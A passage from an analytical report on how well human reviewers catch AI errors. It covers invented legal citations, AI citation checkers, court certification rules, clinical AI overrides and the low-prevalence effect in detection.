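| Non-existent case | No such case exists | A case database with good coverage | 100% |
| Mismatched name | The name and the volume and page belong to different cases | The database entry, to compare the two | 97.1% |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the passage is on another page | A copy of the decision with official page numbers | 18.2% |
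| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the decision | The full text, to search for the words | 82.6% |
| Misrepresented holding | The case is real but does not support the point | The decision itself, to read the relevant parts | 84.0% |

The first kind is the simplest because a database search is enough to identify it, without any legal judgement. For example, a self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist.

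In a Pennsylvania lawsuit against Colgate-Palmolive, the plaintiff's lawyer cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs." with a number from Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The number belongs to an unrelated case, Dolberry v. Jakob. A reviewer who enters the number and sees a decision open may approve the citation without reading the case name.

Free databases often lack the official page numbers for cases, which come from commercial publishers, so a reviewer without a subscription may be unable to check them. A wrong page number usually does little harm, since the judge can still find the case, although one court in Ohio warned that it would disregard citations with no page reference.

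To find a misquotation, the reviewer has to search the decision for the exact words. One plaintiff attributed a sentence about courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct to Chambers v. NASCO, a real Supreme Court decision that doesn't contain the sentence.

Misrepresented holdings take the most work to check. A lawyer in another Pennsylvania case cited Blackwell v. Eskin for what a plaintiff must show about the precise content of a defamatory statement. The case exists and the citation is correct in form, but the decision doesn't address that point. A reviewer can learn this only by reading the decision, and borderline cases call for judgement. When a second expert on the research team reviewed 40 planted errors of this kind, the two experts agreed on 95% of them.

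The five kinds don't cover every error. Charlotin's database has a separate label for arguments that rest on repealed law. A decision may also exist and say what the brief claims, but have been overruled since. CourtListener, the free database that Liu and colleagues used, does not record whether a decision is still good law.

### How often AI invents cases

To measure the rate, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight ChatGPT models, each the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They started with filings in which courts had found invented citations and wrote requests that could have produced those filings. The models returned more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked them all against CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name didn't match.

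The GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, and a difference that large is very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.001). These rates exclude misquotations and misrepresented holdings, so the share of citations with any error is higher.

The series shows that a firm can't assume each new version invents fewer cases than the last. It covers only one company's free models and stops in late 2025, so it doesn't show how the leading models of late 2026 perform, or how a legal research tool that retrieves real decisions before it writes would perform.

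At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, a brief with 40 citations contains between two and three invented cases on average. If the errors are independent, 93% of such briefs contain at least one, compared with 39% at GPT-4o's rate. A lawyer using GPT-5.1 would have to catch about 99.6% of the invented cases to bring the share of briefs with at least one below 1%. Checking a random half of the citations would still leave at least one invented case in about three out of four briefs.

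Drafts from the newer models also take longer to check because they cite more cases, and less familiar ones. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 was a landmark that other decisions had cited more than 500 times, but for GPT-4o models the figure was as low as 105. A lawyer might be suspicious of a landmark case they had never heard of, but no lawyer knows every minor case.

### What an AI checker finds, and what it flags by mistake

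The detection rates in the table are for GPT-5 with access to legal databases and web search. They indicate which errors someone can find by patiently looking things up, but not how often lawyers would catch them, because no lawyers took part.

Most of the test material came from federal appellate briefs filed before ChatGPT existed. The researchers cut the briefs into short excerpts and planted errors in half of the excerpts. They also added AI-written summaries of court holdings, most of which were wrong. Overall, GPT-5 found 82.8% of the errors with search tools and 63.1% without them.

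The paper's main text and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's blog post on the work, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, agree on the figures they share. An appendix to the paper gives another set for the same checker: 100% for mismatched names, 52.8% for wrong pages, 95.2% for misquotations and 83.2% for misrepresented holdings. These work out to about 84% overall instead of 82.8%, so they probably come from a different run. The two sets are close for invented cases and misrepresented holdings, and differ most for wrong pages, which the checker handled badly in both.

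The 100% score for non-existent cases is probably higher than it would be for real AI errors. The researchers made up those cases by citing court reporters (the series of volumes that publish decisions) that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the California Reporter. An AI inventing a case for a brief is more likely to name a real series, so a reader can't dismiss the citation at a glance. The misquotations may have been harder to catch than real ones, because the researchers changed only a word or two, whereas a text search would find no match for the invented sentence about Chambers v. NASCO.

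False alarms are the checker's main weakness. In a test where about a quarter of citations contained a planted error, only 47.6% of the passages it flagged were wrong. If it raised false alarms at the same rate in drafts by GPT-5.1, where 6.57% of citations were wrong, it would raise about five false alarms for every real error. Claude Code, a commercial agent that the researchers ran with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, was right in 76.1% of its flags, but it found only 62.8% of the errors.

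Many false alarms occurred because a correct citation was missing from CourtListener, which would mislead a person too. The test included 129 such citations. GPT-5 flagged 24% of them as wrong, and a weaker model, Qwen3.5, flagged 66%, apparently because it treated a missing entry as proof that the citation was invented. About 10% of the citations in the full set of old briefs were missing from CourtListener.

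This qualifies the earlier assumption that lookups almost never lead to wrong overrides. Suppose a lawyer checks 1,000 citations by GPT-5.1 in CourtListener alone and strikes every one that doesn't turn up. The lawyer removes at most 66 invented cases, but also about 95 real ones, if the AI's real cases are missing from CourtListener as often as those in the old briefs. The lawyer could have kept most of the 95 by also searching Westlaw, so a failed search in a free database is a reason to look elsewhere before deleting a citation.

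The checker took an average of 16.9 steps per excerpt, or about five per citation. Nearly half of its steps were searches inside decisions it had already retrieved, so there was often more work to do after finding that a case existed.

### What the court database can and cannot show

Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that the latest count from Charlotin's database is 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 (42%), someone cited a real authority for something it does not support.

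The 2026 total exceeds that of all earlier years combined. But in the ABA Journal article *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, Shirley Henderson (2026) reports that Charlotin has found a decrease this year, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. Both could be true if the monthly numbers peaked early in 2026, but the yearly totals can't confirm that.

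Neither trend measures how well lawyers review AI drafts. With a few exceptions for judges' own decisions, the database includes a matter only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It omits invented cases that lawyers delete before filing. Nobody knows how many filings people drafted with AI, so the database can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Lawyers could be catching 99% of inventions or only half, and either would be consistent with the 1,264 matters recorded.

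The database probably also understates the share of misrepresentations among the errors that reach courts. An opposing lawyer who can't find a cited case knows at once that something is wrong, but a misrepresented holding is discovered only if someone reads the decision. Many entries also involve people without a lawyer, so they provide little evidence about professional review.

The entries are more useful for showing how corrections fail. After citing a fabricated case, a plaintiff in Indiana, also without a lawyer, asked to file a "Case Law Verification Index". The court agreed, but the index contained more hallucinations, so the error counts as escaped.

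Professionals can make a less obvious version of the same mistake. Suppose a lawyer searches a decision for a quotation and doesn't find it. Deleting the quotation marks takes a second and fixes the misquotation. But if the AI also made up the legal rule, the brief now states false law as a paraphrase, and a reviewer has to read the decision to catch an error that a text search would have exposed before.

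### The Tenth Circuit's rule

Courts have responded mainly by telling filers to check their filings. On 20 November 2026, the Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule specifically for filings prepared with AI. From 1 January 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves will have to certify that a human has checked the filing. The check must establish that every authority exists, that quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), which draws on the court's published materials and on Reuters.

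That covers all five kinds of error, including the one that can be caught only by reading. Some other rules put more weight on whether the cited authorities exist. The *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, issued by a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, asks each filer to certify that a human reviewed any AI-drafted language for accuracy and that all citations refer to real authorities. The reviewer can be the filer "or another human", such as a paralegal. A paralegal can easily confirm that a case exists, but the lawyer may have to judge whether it supports the argument.

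The Tenth Circuit does not forbid AI use. If a filer breaks the rule, the court can refuse to consider the affected argument, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or impose a fine, among other penalties. It can penalize the lawyer, the client or both.

Critics of such rules say they add nothing. The Fifth Circuit dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough. When the Tenth Circuit proposed its rule in September, its clerk, Chris Wolpert, acknowledged in an interview with Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court kept seeing AI-assisted ones that nobody had checked properly, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026).

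A certificate may prompt a lawyer to check a citation they would otherwise have skipped, and it gives the court a clearer basis for punishing those who sign without checking. It doesn't make an invented case easier to spot, and nobody yet knows how often certificates will work.

Penalties also lower the break-even error rate, because they add to the loss from an escaped error. In one Colorado case in Charlotin's database, a lawyer had to pay $28,000 in fines and costs over nine citation errors, or about $3,100 each. If a lookup costs $10 (a figure chosen for illustration) and always catches an invented case, it pays for itself when more than about one citation in 310 is invented. Even the best GPT-4o model invented one in 81, well above that rate.

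But courts don't notice every invented case. If they noticed and punished only one in ten, the break-even rate would rise to one in 31. The lookup would still be worth its cost with GPT-5.1, which invented one citation in 15, but not with that GPT-4o model. This calculation counts only penalties. A client who loses an appeal because the court struck an argument may lose far more than $3,100, and a lawyer who considers that loss will find the lookup worthwhile at much lower error rates.

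### Invented references in science

Invented citations also appear in scientific papers, where the author faces milder consequences. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented references in some 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The affected papers, about 1% of the more than 4,800 it scanned, had all passed peer review.

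The reviewers' expertise was of little use for spotting invented citations. Peer reviewers judge whether the method is sound and the results are new, and they have little reason to open every item in a list of 50 references. A specialist might notice an unfamiliar paper on their own subject, but new papers appear so often that not recognising one doesn't show it was invented. As with the court database, the count excludes the inventions that reviewers did catch, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

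Here, too, a search usually settles whether the cited work exists, and software can do much of the searching. The loss is also often smaller. An invented reference in a list of background reading misleads a few readers, but one that supports a key assumption could undermine the whole paper.

### Invented findings in medicine

A doctor reviewing a clinical note has no database like Westlaw for checking whether a finding is real. If an AI scribe writes that the patient's lungs were clear when nobody listened to them, the doctor can check only their own memory or, if the clinic keeps one, a recording of the visit. The recording may not help, because a doctor can examine someone without saying anything. A colleague who reads the note later has nothing to check it against.

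An invented normal finding is harder to catch than the invented splint that most of the Seoul physicians deleted. A doctor would have had to apply or order the splint, but doctors write "lungs clear" many times a week, and it could be true of almost any patient.

The figures from Asgari and colleagues imply that up to one primary care note in five contained a major hallucination. Not all of these hallucinations were pure inventions, and newer models may do better. The doctors who found them had a transcript beside each note, which most reviewers don't have at the end of a clinic.

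A reviewer can check some invented clinical findings against the patient's record. If a draft mentions a blood test or a scan, the result should be there, and if it lists a medicine, there should be a prescription. A missing result isn't conclusive, because the patient may have had the test at another hospital, but the doctor then knows what to ask about. Inventions are most likely to survive review if they would have left no record even if true, such as a normal examination or a conversation about side effects.

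### The inventions that survive a lookup

In law, the citation error most likely to get past review is a real case that almost supports the point. Demir's experiment suggests why AI makes this error so often. Demir gave models passages from court opinions with the description of a cited case's holding removed, and asked them to choose the right description from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the right answer with a similar holding from another case, so that "none of these" became correct.

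Six text-generating models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, did so in 30%, but it also rejected all the options in 26% of the passages where one was right. Most of the six were small, inexpensive models, and those with adjustable reasoning ran on a low setting, so the leading models would probably do better. The tendency matters when a lawyer has a weak argument that no case supports, because the AI offers the closest case instead.

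Tools that retrieve real decisions don't solve this. Demir cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. If the tool had attached false propositions to real decisions, a reviewer who checked only whether the cases exist would have found little to object to.

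Better AI could make it less effective to check only that cited cases exist. Suppose a firm's drafts contain 100 citation errors, of which 60 are non-existent or misnamed cases and 40 are misrepresented holdings. A lawyer who looks up every case without reading any catches 60% of the errors. The firm then buys a tool that searches a real database, which reduces the non-existent or misnamed cases to 10 but leaves the 40 misrepresented holdings. The same check now catches 20% of the errors. The lawyer would have to read the decisions to catch the other 40.

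## Correct outputs wrongly overridden, and the case for removing the reviewer

A doctor who weighs an AI's diagnosis against their own can reject a correct answer far more easily than a lawyer who looks up a citation the AI gave. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues allows estimates of both how often doctors override correct diagnoses and how often they catch wrong ones.

### Two rates from one experiment

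Each of the 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 answers. For each question, they first chose an answer unaided. Then they saw the AI's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. The AI ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a clinic could host itself. The physicians received no feedback on whether the AI was right.

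The AI raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but its own answers were right 87.5% of the time. The paper reports the counts for the two middle rows below, and the others follow from its totals.

| Before the physician saw the AI's answer | Answers | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| AI right, physician wrong | 171 | 110 | 61 |
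| AI wrong, physician right | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| AI wrong, physician wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

The physicians corrected 31 of the AI's 92 wrong answers, a catch rate of 34%, and overrode 67 of its 644 right answers, a wrong-override rate of 10%. They therefore ended with 36 fewer right answers than the AI alone. In 61 of the 67 wrong overrides, they had started with a wrong answer and didn't adopt the AI's. In the other six, they had agreed with the AI and then changed their answer.

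In the lung pathology trial described earlier, pathologists using the AI were six points less accurate than the AI alone. They corrected only 26 of its errors, so they must have rejected roughly 340 correct predictions.

| | Dermatology questions | Lung pathology slides |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (*p*) | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| Catch rate (*d*) | 34% | 22% |
| Wrong-override rate (*f*) | 10% | about 7% |
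| Wrong AI outputs corrected | 31 | 26 |
| Correct AI outputs lost | 67 | about 340 |
| Break-even error rate, counting only accuracy | 24% | 24% |

The two break-even rates match by coincidence. Both AIs' error rates were well below them, so on accuracy alone, each group would have done better to accept every answer. Leaving aside the physicians' time, their involvement would still be worthwhile in the dermatology experiment if an escaped error were more than 2.2 times as bad as a wrong override, and in the pathology trial if it were more than about 13 times as bad.

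The dermatology figures may not apply to reviewing finished drafts, because the physicians answered before seeing the AI's answer. They could reject a correct AI answer by keeping their own, whereas a reviewer would have to change the draft. The same physicians might therefore wrongly override fewer drafts, but also catch fewer errors. They also had no patient to examine, and the researchers told them not to consult textbooks or colleagues. The experiment used only questions for which the AI had rated its retrieved sources as sufficient, so it provides little evidence about questions where the sources fall short.

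### When a source seems to support the AI

As described earlier, the physicians resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when no source seemed to support it, but only 34.8% of the time when one did. Apparent support also made them more willing to accept good advice. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) with apparent support and in 17 of 50 (34.0%) without it.

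A weak citation was a reason for physicians to look further, but a poor reason on its own to reject the AI's answer. In the 75 cases where only the physician or only the AI was right and no source seemed supportive, the AI was right in 50. The physicians saved 23 right answers in these cases and lost 33. When a source did seem supportive, they saved eight and lost 28.

These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the citations at random, so questions that produce misleading citations may simply be harder. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with supporting, merely relevant and contradictory sources, which would show how much the citations matter.

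### Overrides at work

The most direct comparison in real care comes from 461 patient visits at Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles. An AI questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment, then physicians saw them and made their own recommendations. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that the AI's recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' in 67.1%.

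In a reply to critics that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler stress that the physicians had access to the AI's recommendations. But access doesn't show that the physicians read them, so it is unknown how much of the ten-point gap came from overrides. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* adds that the study covered simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary, in virtual urgent care. The physicians who judged the answers were also not blinded. The AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases, so a clinic that removed its doctors would still need someone to handle those patients.

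In a randomised study of chest X-rays, AI assistance did not make 227 radiologists more accurate on average, even though the AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure and 90% on another. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the study, attributes this to *automation neglect*, in which the radiologists gave the AI's output less weight than it deserved. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that the AI improved the performance of some radiologists and worsened that of others.

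People also make the opposite mistake of trusting AI too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. It also cites Dell'Acqua's finding that recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully, and made worse choices, than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. A firm therefore can't assume that its staff consistently trust AI too much or too little, and has to measure *d* and *f* for the task in question.

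### The argument against a physician in the loop

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel et al.) uses this kind of evidence to argue that physicians who are there to correct the AI's errors will probably make its work worse. It claims that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. It adds that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together.

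Some evidence for the first step comes from difficult diagnoses. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). In a randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care.

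The essay also draws a parallel with chess, where AI alone had overtaken the best human-AI teams by 2017. But a chess player works from the same board as the computer, whereas a doctor can examine the patient or call the pharmacy and get information the AI doesn't have.

Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. That is a reason to check how they read the evidence, but the meta-analysis they rely on most comes from academics at MIT.

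### Whether a better AI also beats the team

That meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A value of −0.5 means the human-AI team did worse by half a standard deviation.

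| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The last row is the strongest support for Emanuel and his co-authors. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. In one set of experiments, an AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and people working with the AI scored 69%, below the AI alone. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and people working with the AI scored 90%.

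However, −0.54 is an average over very different experiments, and some teams did beat an AI that was better than the human alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. The method is also slightly unfair to teams, because researchers compare each team with whichever of the human or the AI scored higher alone, and sometimes that one was just lucky.

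Newer experiments show the same overall loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without the eight outlying experiments but remains statistically significant. The researchers themselves checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage.

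Emanuel and his co-authors also cite *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Peng Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 clinical studies. It found that teams rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. This supports a weaker claim, because a clinician could add nothing to the AI's accuracy without reducing it. The review also found that clinicians gained more from AI when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. Physicians in the dermatology experiment judged first, so they may have lost more correct answers than they would have if they had seen both together.

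*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cannot settle whether clinicians working with AI do better than AI alone, because its main comparison was between clinicians with and without a language model. The review found ten eligible studies, of which only two measured diagnostic accuracy. Pooling those two, it estimated that clinicians with AI were 1.59 times as likely to be right as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 32.74. Where studies did include AI alone, teams did not always beat it. The review also reports factual error rates of about 26% to 36%, which undermined the gains in documentation quality.

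### Algorithm aversion

Emanuel and his co-authors explain why teams fall short by citing *algorithm aversion*, people's tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even when they know it is more accurate. They report that it appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. The 75% figure doesn't measure what share of good advice a hospital's doctors will reject.

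Aversion is only part of the problem. In the dermatology experiment, physicians failed to adopt the AI's right answer in 36% of the cases where they were wrong, but they also gave up their own right answer in 35% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Telling them to trust the AI more would reduce the first kind of error and increase the second. When the AI is right far more often than it is wrong, this improves accuracy, which is the case for removing the reviewer, but it also means accepting nearly all of the AI's errors.

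Aversion to AI may matter less when a doctor signs a finished draft, because the AI's version stands unless the doctor changes it. An overworked reviewer is then more likely to let errors through than to rewrite good sentences.

The essay's other explanation is deskilling. Endoscopists who used AI in colonoscopies have shown signs of losing some of their own skill. If the same happens to reviewers, they will catch a smaller share of errors over time, and review will become less valuable. But removing reviewers would not preserve their skills either, and a hospital may need those skills when the AI has no answer.

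### What the critics reply

Most of the evidence for the essay's first step comes from simulated patients or written cases. Robert Wachter, whose book the essay criticises, agrees that AI will often do better when it is given a tidy set of facts, and that "we doctors may sometimes get in the way if we try to intervene". But patients don't know which facts matter. Wachter cites an Oxford study in which AI was much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described a case to it than when it read a prepared one.

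Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the laypeople were relaying someone else's symptoms, and that one described "the worst headache of their life" as a bad headache. They also cite a study of Google's medical AI, AMIE, in which expert physicians rated AMIE favourably for drawing out patients' complaints in 97% of its consultations, and human physicians in 50% of theirs. The patients were actors, so the study doesn't fully answer Wachter.

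Better answers also don't guarantee healthier patients. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care in which AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial didn't test AI without clinicians, but it shows why a gap in scores on written cases may not produce a gap in patient outcomes.

Critics also note, correctly, that the models in the studies are old, but this weakens the evidence on both sides. Emanuel and his co-authors dismiss a meta-analysis that found no clear AI advantage, because 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet their own evidence includes GPT-4, o1-preview and o3, all of which have successors, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) observes. Newer models probably strengthen the first step of the argument, but we can't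 infer from them whether physicians now handle AI's advice better or worse. Many participants in the earlier studies had never used such a system, according to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026).

Physicians using an AI that outperforms them do not always do worse than the AI alone. In one early trial, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it scored 76%. But in a later trial with five cases, 46 doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues also did nearly as well as their AI.

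Such results don't prove that the teams were as good as the AI alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with AI had 1.24 times the AI's odds of success, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so the teams could have been much worse or much better.

Perhaps the most important objection is that nearly all these experiments concern taking advice rather than reviewing drafts, which sometimes works better. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85.4% of ratings were 4 or higher for AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 64.6% for texts by physicians alone and 53.3% for unedited AI drafts. The study took place at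 one centre and measured opinions rather than errors. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found losses in choices between fixed options and a small, statistically non-significant gain in open-ended work.

The experiments also mostly measure average accuracy, which can fall even when review prevents more harm than it causes. The essay could therefore be right about accuracy in a clinic but wrong about care there. Defenders of review would still have to show that physicians catch the dangerous errors, and the low catch rates reported earlier make that hard to assume.

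### Making an override safer

A hospital can keep the review but make some overrides harder, instead of removing the reviewer or letting them change whatever they like.

One way is to require evidence, such as the surgeon's note in the blood thinner example. The requirement must block a larger share of bad overrides than of good ones. In the dermatology experiment, blocking half of each kind would still leave about twice as many losses as gains. To improve on the AI's accuracy there, a rule would have to let good overrides through at more than 2.2 times the rate of bad ones.

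The evidence also has to settle the point, not merely seem to support it. Chanda and colleagues suggest that AI tools show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, and that physicians be required to make an explicit check before changing their answer.

A second reader could review only the proposed overrides instead. Between 98 and 142 of the 736 final answers in the experiment differed from the AI's, so the second reader would see fewer than one in five. Suppose this reader approved 80% of the good overrides and 30% of the bad ones. (Both figures are invented.) The team would gain about 25 correct answers and lose about 20, making it slightly more accurate than the AI. If the second reader shares the first one's misconceptions, the gain disappears. The second reader also can't catch AI errors that the first reviewer accepted.

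The rule for overriding an AI need not be the same in both directions. A hospital might let a doctor order an extra test without approval but require a colleague's agreement before the doctor dismisses an AI's warning of cancer, because a wrong override would do the most harm there.

Reviewers may also get better at choosing their overrides if they learn how earlier ones turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions that told participants the right answer after each case. Teams that received both feedback and explanations of the AI's output tended to beat the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = 0.30), though the interval included zero. Teams with explanations but no feedback did worse than that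 benchmark (*g* = −0.31). No study had randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the gap. In hospitals, the right answer may arrive months later or never, but audits could at least show doctors which of their past overrides were mistakes.

Another possibility is to divide the work. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this comparison was exploratory. A doctor might check the facts that only the patient can confirm and leave the choice between similar diagnoses to the AI.

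These safeguards must get stricter as the AI improves. If the AI erred on 2% of answers, and reviewers caught errors and wrongly overrode correct answers at the same rates as the dermatology physicians, a safeguard would have to be about 15 times as likely to allow a good override as a bad one. A second opinion is unlikely to be that selective, but checking the patient's record for a stopped prescription might be.

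## Why reviewers catch less when errors become rare

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer catches the same share of errors whether the AI gets 10% of its outputs wrong or 0.1%. That is probably too optimistic. Because of the low-prevalence effect, people may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they are trying to find them. Reviewers also have less reason to try as the AI improves. Either effect can lower the catch rate even if the reviewer is as skilled as before.

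### The low-prevalence effect

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Prevalence*, the share of images that contain a target, corresponds to the AI's error rate in AI review.

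The usual explanation comes from *signal detection theory*, which distinguishes between how well someone can tell targets from harmless objects (their *sensitivity*) and how much evidence they require before reporting a target (their *criterion*). For example, a lawyer might give every clause a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flag those above 50. Wrong clauses tend to score higher than correct ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. If the lawyer starts flagging only clauses above 70, they will miss more errors and raise fewer false alarms, although their sensitivity is unchanged. If they lost sensitivity instead, the scores would overlap more, and no threshold could fully make up for it.

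*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true shift is probably smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

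When reviewers demand more evidence before overriding the AI, they miss more errors but also wrongly override fewer correct outputs. The earlier reviewer, who catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs, lowers accuracy by 4.15 points when the AI errs 1% of the time. If this reviewer demands enough evidence that they catch only 50% of errors, their wrong-override rate drops to about 0.6%, assuming their sensitivity stays the same and their suspicion scores follow bell curves. In 1,000 outputs, they now catch five errors instead of eight but wrongly override about six correct outputs instead of 50, so review lowers accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

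As errors become rare, it is sensible for reviewers to require stronger evidence before overriding the AI, provided that a missed error and a wrong override are equally bad. This is dangerous when a missed error is much worse, as when a reviewer overlooks a tumour or a bomb.

### Radiologists, game players and cell images

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. Even then, only about 1% of the scans in that work showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the hospital.

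The radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy scans in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had missed more in the clinic only because they changed their criterion for flagging a scan, their false alarms should have fallen from 27% to about 10%. Something else, such as interruptions or tiredness, may therefore have made the scans harder to judge in the clinic. Evans and colleagues could not separate the effect of rarity from the effects of other differences between a working day and an experiment, though they doubt that the radiologists were less motivated when they thought the patients were real.

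A later study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, also supports this. Radiologists read a test set with far more cancers than usual. They found markedly more of the cancers than the original screening of the same women had, but also raised markedly more false alarms.

People can become much worse at finding targets that are very rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection fell by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in an item's frequency. It depended on how often each type of item appeared,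 not only on how often illegal items appeared overall. A doctor who often corrects an AI's clumsy wording might therefore still miss the one dose in a thousand that the AI gets wrong.

The most recent field experiment shows that people respond to how common targets seem to be. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images, look for cancerous white blood cells. In every group, 20% of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in other images, told users the right answers to those afterwards, and varied how many of them showed cancer.

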